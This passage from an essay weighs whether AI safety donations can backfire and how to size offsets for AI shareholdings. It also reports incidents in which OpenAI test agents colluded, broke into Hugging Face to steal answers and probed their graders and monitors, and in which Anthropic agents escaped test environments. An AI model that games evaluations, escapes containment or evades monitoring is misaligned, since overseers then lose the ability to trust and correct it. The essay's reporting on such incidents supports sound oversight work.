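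Wang and colleagues also found that a useless strategy scored well on one of the safety tests, in which models judge whether an agent's past behaviour was unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" earned 0.69 out of 1, a higher score than five of the 21 models with valid results. A donor should therefore be wary of a charity whose main evidence of success is a rising score on a safety test.

### Trained people who go on to build AI

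Safety funders pay for training and early careers, but they cannot control what people do afterwards. For example, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have funded Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, according to *Expert Survey* (2025). In 2025, three people who had worked at Epoch founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims to automate all work.

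Their departure does not show that funding Epoch was a mistake. The founders were skilled enough to have started an AI company without first working there, and Epoch still publishes data that governments and safety researchers use. But its research may help developers directly. One respondent in *Expert Survey* worried that research on predicting new AI abilities could also advance abilities with dangerous uses, which might cancel out the benefit to safety.

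Suppose a fellowship trains 100 people. Because of it, 40 do safety work they would not otherwise have done, and five take jobs building AI. The fellowship does more harm than good only if each of the five does, on average, over eight times as much harm as each of the 40 does good. That is unlikely if all five become ordinary engineers but quite possible if one founds a successful AI company, so a programme's record may depend on one or two of its graduates.

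Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes because it was unsure whether the programme had done more good than harm. Its staff worried that they had helped speed up AI.

### Tests that cause incidents

A test for dangerous abilities has to give a model some chance to use them, and the model may then do real damage. In July 2026, AI agents taking an internal test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, using a secret message board they had improvised on a shared server, and that 700 took part in the attack. METR knows of similar cases at Anthropic, where agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

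Better security may not solve the problem for long. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told Axios that relying on security alone is a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

The usual defence of testing is that it is better to discover dangerous behaviour in a test than after customers have the model. That defence is weaker in this case because, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Still, customers might later have used another model with the same tendencies.

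No safety charity ran the test, so the incident is not evidence that donations to outside testers have done harm. It does show what could go wrong if a charity tests very capable models on its own computers, especially if it has a smaller security team than OpenAI.

### Advocacy that provokes opposition

Campaigns for AI regulation can make opponents more determined. In September 2026, Trump administration officials publicly attacked effective altruism for promoting fears about AI (Forlini 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Some people worry that such attacks will break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules.

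The administration also resisted regulation because it feared losing ground to China and feared that slower AI development would bring down the stock market. It would probably have opposed strict rules even if no charity had campaigned for them. Advocates may have made the dispute more partisan than it needed to be, but Forlini reports that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the attacks began, and that 63% of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

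Both sides can cite these events, because officials became more hostile while the public became more concerned. Nobody knows how much campaigners contributed to either change. Whether campaigning does more good than harm also depends on who ends up making the decisions, because a campaign that annoys officials may still succeed if voters later replace them.

### What outside investigators and policy groups have changed

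The Hugging Face incident is also some of the best evidence that safety organisations help. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had recently documented dozens of other cases of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, across all the major AI companies. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent investigators examine the worst ones.

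OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carry out such an investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that after getting the answers, the agents had kept working together, studying the system that would score them and might catch them cheating, and looking for ways to manipulate it. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage.

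OpenAI would still have published a report without the outside researchers, and it had also hired CrowdStrike, a commercial security company, to check its main findings. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought OpenAI's report left most of the important questions unanswered and found the independent report far more revealing. OpenAI says the outside assessment also informed its own analysis.

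Donors made part of this possible. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A security company could have traced how the agents got in, but it would have had less reason to study why they pursued high scores so strongly.

The investigation had serious limits. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. One of those agents had taken part in the attack. The researchers don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm that. They also concentrated on one week in July, although in May OpenAI had noticed signs of agents escaping their test environments. The new facts they uncovered about the danger will reduce it only if somebody acts on them.

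Policy groups can point to changes in the law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill backed by several safety groups that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill that safety groups had also pressed for. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

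Some of that would have happened without them. Several companies already published safety plans voluntarily, and the European Union was introducing similar requirements. The law's main contribution may be to stop companies from quietly dropping their plans when competition gets tougher. If so, most of its benefit is still to come and depends on how firmly California enforces it.

Ren and colleagues point to some methods that make models much harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable. These methods are less likely to backfire than RLHF because they add less commercial value.

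### Why the net effect is hard to judge

Nobody can compare this world with one that had no AI safety organisations, the way medical researchers compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Campos and Schiff add that an extinction can happen only once, so funders cannot learn from earlier ones. Funders also lack measures like the animal counts and water quality tests that environmental groups can use.

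Even decades without a catastrophe would tell a donor very little. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without safety work, and that she thinks it equally likely that the work halves this chance or does nothing. If no catastrophe happens, she should become only slightly more confident that the work helped:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51.4%

Donors therefore have to judge the work by more immediate results, such as published papers, new laws or test scores. These can improve while the danger grows. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, with GPT-5. GPT-2 cannot help anyone design a weapon. Even if GPT-5's developers put much more work into its safety, it can do far more harm, because the knowledge that makes it a good chemistry tutor could also help someone make poison.

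#### Whether slower is safer

People who agree about what a project did may still disagree about whether it was good. For example, if a campaign delays powerful AI by a month, some will consider the delay beneficial and others harmful.

The usual reason to prefer a slower pace is that safety researchers need time with each generation of models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if companies replace each generation twice as quickly, researchers will have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of ability.

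More money cannot fully replace that time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that moves all its computing power into safety research, which gives its safety researchers 20 times as much. In the model, half of their original rate of learning does not depend on computing power and the other half grows with its square root, so the rate rises to only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74 times the original.

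The same model includes a rival about a year behind the leading companies. In its illustrative scenario, the last stage of AI development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate the risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. But the leading companies can delay by only about a year before the rival catches up. Slowing down makes everyone safer until then, after which the benefit depends on how careful the rival is.

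Christiano is sceptical about slowing down early. He expects researchers to do most of the useful safety work when AI systems are close to being dangerous, because they can then study the real problems. If companies spend less now, they may increase their spending faster later, leaving less time at the stage that matters most. He thinks speeding up AI by a few weeks in 2022 did little harm. Someone who accepts the argument in *Against racing to AGI* would consider it clearly harmful.

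#### Who does the judging

Most people who know enough to judge safety work have a personal interest in the answer. Christiano was assessing his own research when he defended RLHF, and Moskovitz was defending a grant he had funded. OpenAI's staff reviewed the foundation's account of the grant before publication. Critics can be biased too, since many have publicly opposed the AI companies for years and would find it awkward to change their minds.

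### How funders handle the disagreement

Large funders have to make these judgements, so some combine the views of several people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of Tallinn's giving, asks each adviser to estimate how much good every additional dollar would do at each organisation. A computer program then turns the estimates into grants. There is no fixed pass mark, so an organisation can get a small grant if advisers think that only its first $100,000 would do much good.

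The process deliberately favours an organisation that one adviser loves over one that every adviser mildly likes. This helps unusual projects, but it also makes harmful ones more likely to get through. Suppose five advisers judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. Now suppose they judge a strange but good project, and each has a 40% chance of seeing its value:

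| Rule for funding a project | Funds the harmful project | Funds the good project |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser in favour is enough | 67% | 92% |
| At least three of the five must be in favour | 6% | 32% |

The first rule is better if bad grants only waste money, because it finds nearly all of the good projects. If bad grants can make AI more dangerous, the second rule may be better, even though it misses two-thirds of the good projects. The fund's advisers may catch some of the mistakes that the first rule would let through in the debates that Tallinn described.

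Pooling advisers' opinions works less well when they all make the same mistake, which may happen if all five belong to the same community and have read the same arguments. Their five opinions are then worth little more than one. A fund can reduce this problem by including people who think the whole field has done harm, provided that their objections can reduce a grant. If advisers can only decline to support a project, one who fears it will backfire has no more influence than one who is indifferent.

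Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for AI policy after ChatGPT drew politicians' attention to AI. This probably improved its chance of making a difference, but it also moved money into work whose value depends more on whether slower AI development is safer.

### Comparing the kinds of safety work

AI safety work has no single sign, because the five kinds can go wrong for different reasons:

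| Kind of work | It probably helps if | It probably harms if |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | It makes models safer without making them more capable | It mainly gives companies a better product sooner |
| Evaluations and investigations | Companies or governments act on the findings | The model escapes from the test, or a pass makes people less careful than they should be |
| Policy work | The rules apply to all serious rivals, and a slower pace is safer | The rules hold back careful developers and leave reckless ones free |
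| Advocacy | It wins more support for good rules than it loses | It turns safety into a partisan cause or unites its opponents |
| Training | People do safety work that they would not otherwise have done | Some of them use their new skills to build more capable AI |

Funding independent investigations of AI incidents looks like the safest choice for the saver. Investigators can learn from what has already happened without running dangerous tests. She also doesn't have to decide whether slower AI development is safer, because more accurate information about how AI agents misbehave is useful either way. The main danger is that a company will gain more trust than it deserves by cooperating.

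Technical research comes next if the saver can find a project that companies wouldn't fund themselves. Research on detecting hidden goals in a model is a better candidate than research on making it follow instructions, which every company already wants. Even detection research can help a company sell its models, because customers may buy more from a company they trust.

Policy work and advocacy could do more good than either, because a law affects every company it covers. They are also riskier, and a donor who agrees with Christiano about slowing AI development early may think some successful campaigns do harm. She could still support rules that give governments more information, such as a duty to report incidents, because these would be valuable however fast AI develops.

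Training programmes are the hardest to judge in advance. A donor can ask where a programme's earlier graduates work now and how many went on to build more capable AI, but the programme's effect also depends on what they would probably have done without it. If it recruits machine-learning engineers who already had offers from AI companies, it adds few people to those companies, even if half of its graduates end up there. But a programme that recruits biologists or lawyers and sends a few of them to AI companies may be adding people who would never have gone.

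## How large an offset must be when the donation may backfire

Even a donor who chooses carefully among research, policy work and training programmes can't be certain that her gift will do good. If she can estimate the probability that it will backfire, she can work out how much more to give to compensate.

### Dickens's model for a chatbot subscription

The best-developed calculation of this kind deals with customers of AI companies, not their shareholders. In 2025 Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, estimated how much someone should donate to AI safety work to offset a subscription to a chatbot. He worried that the revenue helps a company build dangerous AI slightly sooner. His model has four inputs:

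| Input | Dickens's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Company value added by $1 of revenue | About $7 | A typical start-up in 2025 |
| Extra money raised and spent for each $1 of value | 5 to 20 cents | AI companies' past fundraising, and start-ups in general |
| AI companies' total spending in 2026 | $66 billion | Money that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had raised |
| Yearly cost of cancelling all the harm | $300 million to $10 billion | 10 to 100 times current safety spending of $30 million to $100 million |

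The steps are easiest to follow for one month of a $20 subscription. Take 10 cents for the second input and $5 billion for the last:

1. The $20 of revenue adds 7 × $20 = $140 to the company's value.
2. The company raises and spends 10% of that, or $14.
3. This is about one part in 4.7 billion of all AI companies' spending.
4. The same fraction of $5 billion is $1.06, so the customer should donate about 5 cents for each dollar she pays.

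With this method, Dickens had to estimate only what it would cost to cancel all the harm. He didn't have to estimate how likely AI is to kill everyone or how much of the companies' money goes into building new models, both of which are hard questions.

He gave ranges for the uncertain inputs and combined them by computer. The mean offset was 87 cents of donations per dollar spent on the subscription, but the median was 6 cents.

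The gap between the mean and the median arises because Dickens's model multiplies uncertain numbers. Suppose an answer is the product of two inputs, and each is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10. The median product is 1, but the mean is nearly 14, and four-fifths of that mean comes from the one case in nine where both inputs are 10. Most of Dickens's gap probably comes from his first uncertain input, how much revenue raises a company's value, because his ranges for the other two are too narrow to produce it. He could see reasons to think the effect was "hardly at all", but also reasons to think it was large, since Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of 36 times its revenue.

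An offsetter who wants to cancel her expected harm shouldn't use the median offset, because it doesn't reflect how bad the unlikely cases are. The mean offset is too high, because it averages the exact offset over every possibility, whereas she has to pick one amount in advance. Suppose her subscription causes $1 of AI spending, and a donated dollar is equally likely to cut AI spending by $50 or by 50 cents. The exact offset is either 2 cents or $2, which averages $1.01. But a donated dollar cuts spending by $25.25 on average, so donating 4 cents is enough to make the expected good equal the expected harm. If Dickens's ranges for safety spending and its multiplier are 90% intervals, the same correction lowers his 87 cents to roughly 50 cents.

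Dickens says he has no clue what it would cost to cancel all the harm. He assumes in his model that enough money would make AI safe, which he calls clearly false, and he doubts that even 100 times as much alignment research would be enough without policy work and advocacy. He also assumes that a new donation does as much good as the average dollar the field already spends. He says paying Anthropic might be good if it is the least dangerous company, and he is unsure whether offsetting makes moral sense. He still decided to donate $240 a year, the same amount he pays for Claude.

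The model also leaves out the simplest effect of a subscription, which is that the company can spend whatever remains of the $20 after paying to run the chatbot. In a forum discussion that Watts started, one commenter treated a $20 payment as a windfall for the company and thought $10 a year to a fund for work on long-term risks would more than offset a $20-a-month subscription. That is about 4 cents per dollar, close to Dickens's median, but it was a quick guess. For a more careful estimate, the commenter suggested assuming that a 1% rise in safety spending cancels a 1% rise in spending on AI capabilities. With Dickens's totals, a customer would then owe 11 to 36 cents a year.

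Much of the difference between 36 cents a year and Dickens's $240 comes from how much safety spending is assumed necessary to offset AI spending. The commenter's rule implies that doubling the safety budget would make up for a doubling of AI spending. Dickens thinks cancelling the harm of AI spending would take 10 to 100 times the safety budget.

### The model with 2026 spending

Dickens's estimate of $66 billion a year for AI spending was too low from the start, because his own assumptions give $84 billion. He assumed that the three companies had raised about $63 billion, that they did half of all AI spending, and that the money would last 18 months.

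Actual spending has been far higher. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.5 billion in the third. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and $10 billion in those quarters and adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion, which implies costs of $16.8 billion and $20.9 billion. Together, the two companies spent about $66 billion in six months, which is what Dickens expected the whole industry to spend in a year.

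Some of this money did not go into AI. Anthropic's third-quarter costs include $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' gifts to charity, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). But the total leaves out xAI, the third company on Dickens's list, which is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX put $16.44 billion into AI equipment and buildings in the third quarter alone, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

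At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI would spend about $150 billion a year. A broader measure is the capital spending of Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) puts at $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Adding the two figures would count some money twice, because the rent Anthropic pays companies like Google for computers helps fund their data centres.

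If the other inputs stay the same, the required donation falls as spending rises:

| AI spending in 2026 | Mean donation per $1 of subscription | Median |
|---|---|---|
| $66 billion (Dickens) | 87 cents | 6 cents |
| $150 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 38 cents | 2.6 cents |
| $740 billion (four large technology companies) | 8 cents | 0.5 cents |

The model gives this odd result because it treats the total harm as fixed. When companies spend more, each customer's payment is a smaller share of total spending, so she owes a smaller share of the cost of cancelling the harm. If cancelling all the harm costs $5 billion, each donated dollar cancels the harm from $13 of AI spending when companies spend $66 billion, but from $148 when they spend $740 billion. Higher AI spending alone seems unlikely to make safety work 11 times as effective.

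The cost of cancelling the harm probably rises too. If it rose in proportion to spending, the range would be about $3.4 billion to $112 billion at the highest spending level, and the mean would still be 87 cents. Some safety work does become more expensive as spending grows, because researchers need more computing power to study larger models. Other costs rise less. A good method for detecting deception may work on many models, and drafting a law costs about the same however much companies spend, although richer companies can pay more to oppose it. The answer for 2026 is therefore likely between 8 and 87 cents, if Dickens's other inputs were right.

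One of the worked example's assumptions has since become easier to check. Anthropic sold 5.4% of itself at a price that valued it at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If each extra dollar of yearly revenue had raised its value by $22, the offering would have brought in $1.19 more per extra dollar. The example assumed 70 cents, so using $1.19 instead would raise the required donation by 70%.

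### Applying the model to shares

Buying existing shares gives a company no revenue, so for a shareholder, pass-through replaces the first two inputs in Dickens's model. At a pass-through of 0.01, the saver's $30,000 of AI shares leads to $300 of extra spending. With the other inputs unchanged, at $66 billion of total spending and a cost of $5 billion to cancel all of it, she would owe about $23. Dickens's full range for that cost gives an offset between $1.36 and $45. The METR employee's estimate that a donated dollar cuts AI spending by $50 gives an offset of $6, within that range.

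A subscriber pays every month and so needs to make an offset every month. The saver's $300 is the effect of keeping her current holding, and she needs to offset it only once. If she also puts $500 a month into the fund, about $150 of that buys AI shares, which adds $1.50 a month to AI spending.

### Allowing for the chance of harm

Dickens's model doesn't account for the possibility that a donation makes AI more dangerous. The following formula, which is new and not part of his model, adds that possibility.

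Let H be the harm that the donor wants to offset, measured in dollars of AI spending. Suppose each dollar she gives has a probability p of doing an amount of good b, measured in the same way, and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. The expected good from each dollar is

p × b − (1 − p) × b = (2p − 1) × b

To make the expected good equal the harm, she must give

H / ((2p − 1) × b)

For the saver, H is $300. The table shows what she would owe if a successful donated dollar cuts AI spending by $50, and if it cuts it by only $1:

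| Chance that the gift helps | Gift needed if b = 50 | Gift needed if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 | $300 |
| 90% | $7.50 | $375 |
| 75% | $12 | $600 |
| 60% | $30 | $1,500 |
| 55% | $60 | $3,000 |
| 51% | $300 | $15,000 |
| 50% or less | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

A moderate chance of backfire raises the required donation surprisingly little. If the saver thinks there is a one in four chance that the gift does harm, she has to give only twice as much. But the amount grows very quickly as the chance of harm nears 50%. Someone who thinks the gift has a 55% chance of helping has to give $60, while someone who puts that chance at 51% has to give $300, and few people could defend a difference of 4 percentage points in such an estimate.

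If the chance of success is below 50%, the donation increases the expected harm. Suppose the saver gives $60 because she thinks the chance is 55%, but a fair reading of the evidence would put it at 45%. Her gift then adds $300 of expected harm, doubling the harm she was trying to cancel.

A large gift that may backfire is also a gamble. With b = 50, the $60 gift does good or harm equal in size to the harm from $3,000 of AI spending. After counting the $300 of harm from her stake, the saver has a 55% chance of having done $2,700 of good and a 45% chance of having done $3,300 of harm. These cancel on average, but either outcome is about ten times as large as the harm she began with. She can accept this if she thinks her duty is to leave other people's expected risk unchanged, but if she wanted to avoid gambling with their lives, the gift has made things worse.

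She could reduce the gamble by splitting the money among charities that might fail for unrelated reasons. That wouldn't lower the amount she owes, and it wouldn't help much if the charities all backfired for the same reason, such as wrongly assuming that slower AI development is safer.

#### When the possible good and harm differ in size

A backfire need not be as large as a success. If a donated dollar does good g with probability p and harm h otherwise, the required gift is

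H / (p × g − (1 − p) × h)

The gift can work only if p is greater than h / (g + h). With H = $300 and g = 50, the saver would need to give:

| Harm if the gift backfires (h) | The gift can work if its chance of helping is above | Gift at 90% | Gift at 75% | Gift at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | $6.82 | $8.57 | $13.04 |
| 50 | 50% | $7.50 | $12 | $60 |
| 100 | 67% | $8.57 | $24 | No amount |
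| 500 | 91% | No amount | No amount | No amount |

The last row might describe a training programme with a small chance of producing the founder of a major AI company. A donor could be 90% sure that such a programme helps and still be unable to use it as an offset.

Many grants also have no effect. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of doing good, a 10% chance of doing equal harm, and a 60% chance of doing neither. With b = 50, its expected good is (0.3 − 0.1) × 50 = $10 per dollar, so the saver needs to give $30. The project can offset the stake even though it probably won't help, because it is more likely to help than to harm.

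### When the stake and the donation share the same doubt

These formulas assume that the stake does harm and that only the sign of the donation's effect is in doubt. But the main reason to think the saver's shares do harm is that they speed up AI development. If slower development were more dangerous, perhaps because it let a reckless rival catch up, her shares would do a little good and a campaign to slow AI down would do harm.

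The two signs are therefore linked. Suppose the saver gives $6 to a campaign that cuts AI spending by $50 for each dollar it receives. The next table, also a new derivation, shows the results, with good as positive and harm as negative:

| | Slower AI is safer | Slower AI is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares, which adds $300 of AI spending | −300 | +300 |
| Give $6 to the campaign, which removes $300 | +300 | −300 |
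| Do both | 0 | 0 |

The saver has left AI spending where it would have been without her, so she has made no difference to the danger, whichever column is right.

The formula gives the same answer if p is the probability that slower AI is safer. The expected harm of the stake is then (2p − 1) × $300, because the stake does good if slower AI is more dangerous. The expected good of a donated dollar is (2p − 1) × $50. Dividing the harm by the good cancels (2p − 1) and leaves $6. The earlier calculation gave $60 at p = 55% because it counted the stake as harmful in every case. If the saver gave $60 to this campaign, she would remove $3,000 of AI spending after adding $300, and so would be betting that slower AI is safer.

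A donor can therefore offset her stake without settling one of the most disputed questions in AI safety, even if she can't justify a probability for any answer. Dickens, by contrast, thinks slower is safer and wants to do as much good as he can, so he has no reason to stop once his donations offset his subscription. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he says he wants to raise the chance of a global ban on superintelligent AI that lasts until someone proves it safe.

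### What the cancellation requires

The saver's gift cancels the effect of her stake only if the two change AI spending by the same amount. If the campaign cuts spending by only $10 per dollar donated, her $6 removes $60 of the $300 her stake adds, leaving $240. If it cuts spending by $100 per dollar, she removes $600, which is $300 too much. In either case she has again made a small bet on whether slower AI is safer. Nobody knows how much campaigns reduce AI spending with anything close to the precision needed to avoid this.

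She also has to know that the campaign slows AI. It might provoke companies into spending more on lobbying, or make a government think it is falling behind. Suppose there is an 80% chance that each donated dollar removes $50 of AI spending and a 20% chance that it adds $50. On average it removes $30, so she would need to give $10. The sign-adjusted formula still applies, but its probability now concerns the campaign's effect on AI spending. That effect is easier to study than whether slower AI would be safer, since researchers can at least observe new laws and companies' budgets.

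The two effects must also be of the same kind. A campaign for a ban has a small chance of stopping a great deal of development, whereas the saver's shares slightly increase it. The saver might think that a little less spending would be safer but that a ban would push research into secret military projects. In that case, donating to the campaign wouldn't offset her shares, even if it reduced expected spending by as much as they increased it.

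The employee faces a similar problem if her company is unusually careful. Her shares may help that company in particular, while a campaign for limits slows every company, so the two could both do good or both do harm. To cancel the effect of her shares, she would need a campaign that affected her company as much as they do, and such a campaign may not exist.

Much technical research doesn't cancel the stake either, because it doesn't mainly work by changing the speed of development. Suppose the saver's gift pays for research with an effect as large as $300 of AI spending. Combined with her stake, the result depends on what sort of research it is:

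| Gift | Total if slower AI is safer | Total if slower AI is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign that slows AI | 0 | 0 |
| Research that makes models safer at any speed | 0 | +600 |
| Research that mainly helps companies sell models | −600 | +600 |

The best donation here is to research that makes models safer however fast AI develops, but the saver has to be right that the research works. If it mainly gives companies a better product, as critics think RLHF did, it speeds up AI just as her shares do. Her donation then doubles her effect on AI spending in the case where she has most reason to offset it.

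Judged only by results, a campaign against AI development is thus the most natural match for AI shares. Barry and Cullity would still give the saver little or no credit for it, and Berkey's rule would require her to spend at least what it would cost to remove her share of the risk through research. That could easily be more than $6, and spending that much on the campaign would more than offset her share of the risk.

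### Selling the shares instead

Selling is a simpler way to avoid betting on whether slower AI is safer. If the saver moves her $30,000 into other shares, she removes the $300 of AI spending directly. She doesn't need to know how effective a campaign is, or whether it might backfire. An error in the pass-through doesn't matter either, because selling her shares removes about as much effect as they had.

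Selling does cost her some diversification, which the earlier example put at the equivalent of 34 cents a year for the first $1,000 and $304 a year for all $30,000. This table compares ten years of that cost with a single gift that certainly works:

| AI shares sold | AI spending removed | Cost of added risk over ten years | Equivalent gift if b = 50 | Equivalent gift if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
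| $100 | $1 | 3 cents | 2 cents | $1 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $3.40 | 20 cents | $10 |
| $30,000 | $300 | $3,040 | $6 | $300 |

If a donated dollar removes $50 of AI spending, giving is cheaper in all three cases, and far cheaper than selling everything. If it removes only $1, the saver should sell first, because selling is cheaper than giving for amounts up to about $3,000. She could then offset the rest of the stake with a donation.

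The chance of backfire makes selling more attractive. With b = 1 and a 55% chance that a campaign slows AI, the saver would need to give $3,000 to offset the whole stake. Selling everything would cost almost the same, and the gift would still leave her with a large gamble. At 51%, she would need to give $15,000. But if b is 50, selling everything is cheaper only when the chance of success is within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

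Selling may cost the saver more than this if she expects AI shares to do well, and nothing if she thinks they are overpriced. She may also owe tax on the sale, though usually not if the shares are in a retirement account.

The employee's position is different because most of her wealth is in one company. Selling some of her stock when the lock-up ends would make her finances safer, so apart from tax, she would be better off removing her share of the AI spending this way. Offsetting the $50,000 of spending that her stake supports would take $1,000 if each donated dollar certainly removed $50, but $500,000 if each had a 55% chance of removing $1 and a 45% chance of adding $1. Unless she has a strong reason to expect her company to beat the market, she could sell most of the stock and donate whatever she likes without working out an exact offset.

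## Giving when no probability can be put on the sign

The calculations so far depend on the probability that a gift to AI safety work does good. The saver might put it at 55% one day and 48% the next without having learned anything in between, which would turn her expected benefit into expected harm. Some philosophers conclude that nobody in her position should settle on a single number, though they disagree about what she should do instead.

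### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for saying which of two acts has the better overall consequences. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that only some forms of it are harmless.

Helping an old lady across the road delays her by a few seconds, which delays the people she meets. If one of them conceives a child that day, the delay will probably change which child they have. That child and its descendants will do good and harm for centuries. These effects don't actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or harm, the total will be an average of about 80 units away from zero, which could easily exceed the benefit to the old lady.

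They do cancel in expectation. Helping her might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past, by an exactly parallel chain of events. In cases like this, called simple cluelessness, neither story is more plausible than the other, so Greaves gives them equal probability and they drop out of the comparison.

Her reasoning depends on some version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If all you know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red is 50% if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 10% if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in general, but thinks it clearly holds for mirror-image stories. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 discussion note,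 argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

In complex cluelessness, a person has real reasons to expect an act's long-term effects to be much better, different reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they balance.

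A gift to a safety organisation involves both simple and complex uncertainty. It will change which train a researcher catches, and so who is born in 2060, but those effects cancel in expectation. The dispute over RLHF is complex because the reasons to think it made models safer have little in common with the reasons to think it helped companies sell them, and Christiano and Habryka could not agree on how to weigh the two. Most doubts about the sign of safety work are of this complex kind.

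Greaves also points out that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and few are paralysed by it. Either donors worry too much, or this account does not explain what really troubles them.

### A range of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief given as a range, used when the evidence doesn't support a single number. Suppose the saver thinks the probability that her gift helps, p, could reasonably be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. She thinks the evidence gives her no reason to favor the midpoint, 0.55, over 0.45 or 0.65.

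If a successful dollar does as much good as cutting AI spending by $50, and a backfiring dollar does equal harm, the expected value of each dollar ranges from −$10 when p is 0.4 to +$20 when p is 0.7. A $15 gift would offset her $300 of extra AI spending if p is 0.7, but no gift would if p is 0.5 or less, so she cannot name an amount that works for every admissible probability.

The table shows her options if she has $60 to give, measured in dollars of AI spending, with harm as negative. It assumes that the stake does harm, and leaves out what selling would cost her:

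| Option | p = 0.4 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares, give nothing | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Keep the shares, give $60 | −900 | 0 | +900 |
| Sell the shares, give nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell the shares, give $60 | −600 | +300 | +1,200 |

Under the *maximality rule*, an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value on every admissible probability. The rule forbids keeping the shares, because selling is $300 better in every column whether or not she gives. It permits both giving and not giving, because giving is better in some columns and worse in others.

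Under a *worst-case rule*, she chooses the act whose lowest expected value is highest. That act is selling and giving nothing, because every other option could have a negative expected value.

Someone who insists on one best estimate would pick a probability that the donation does more good than harm, then maximise expected value as usual. On this approach, the saver should sell her shares whether the probability is 0.55 or 0.48, but donate only at 0.55.

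All three rules favor selling, at least where it is cheap, as it is for the saver's first few thousand dollars and for most of the employee's stock once her lock-up ends. The rules differ only on the gift. But if the saver is also unsure whether AI spending does harm, the top row could be positive, and the case for selling becomes as uncertain as the case for giving.

#### Whether to insist on one number

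In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues against always acting on a single estimate, mainly because the choice of estimate is arbitrary. If the evidence supports probabilities of 0.45 and 0.65 equally well, the saver has no reason to act on one rather than the other, and feeling drawn to 0.55 isn't a reason to act on that.

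In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) takes the opposite view. He treats complex cluelessness as a sign that an estimate is fragile, meaning that a little more evidence or thought could change it a lot. He thinks people still make better decisions by using a fragile estimate than by using none. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions even when their numbers feel invented, and he expects similar thinking to help in choosing between good causes.

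Forecasters find out whether they were right, though, and nobody has scored a guess about a charity's total effect on the distant future. Lewis's argument is more convincing for narrower questions, such as whether a company will adopt a safety method within three years. A donor can break her problem into such questions, but she has to combine the answers, and the combined estimate has no track record.

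The other rules have problems too. The worst-case rule is so pessimistic that it can require the saver to refuse a gift that does harm on one admissible probability and enormous good on all the others. It can also require someone to pay to avoid free information. Under maximality, a single outlying probability can be enough to make not giving permissible. If p could be anything from 0.49 to 0.95, the saver may still keep her money, even though giving is better across nearly the whole range.

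### When almost any gift is permissible

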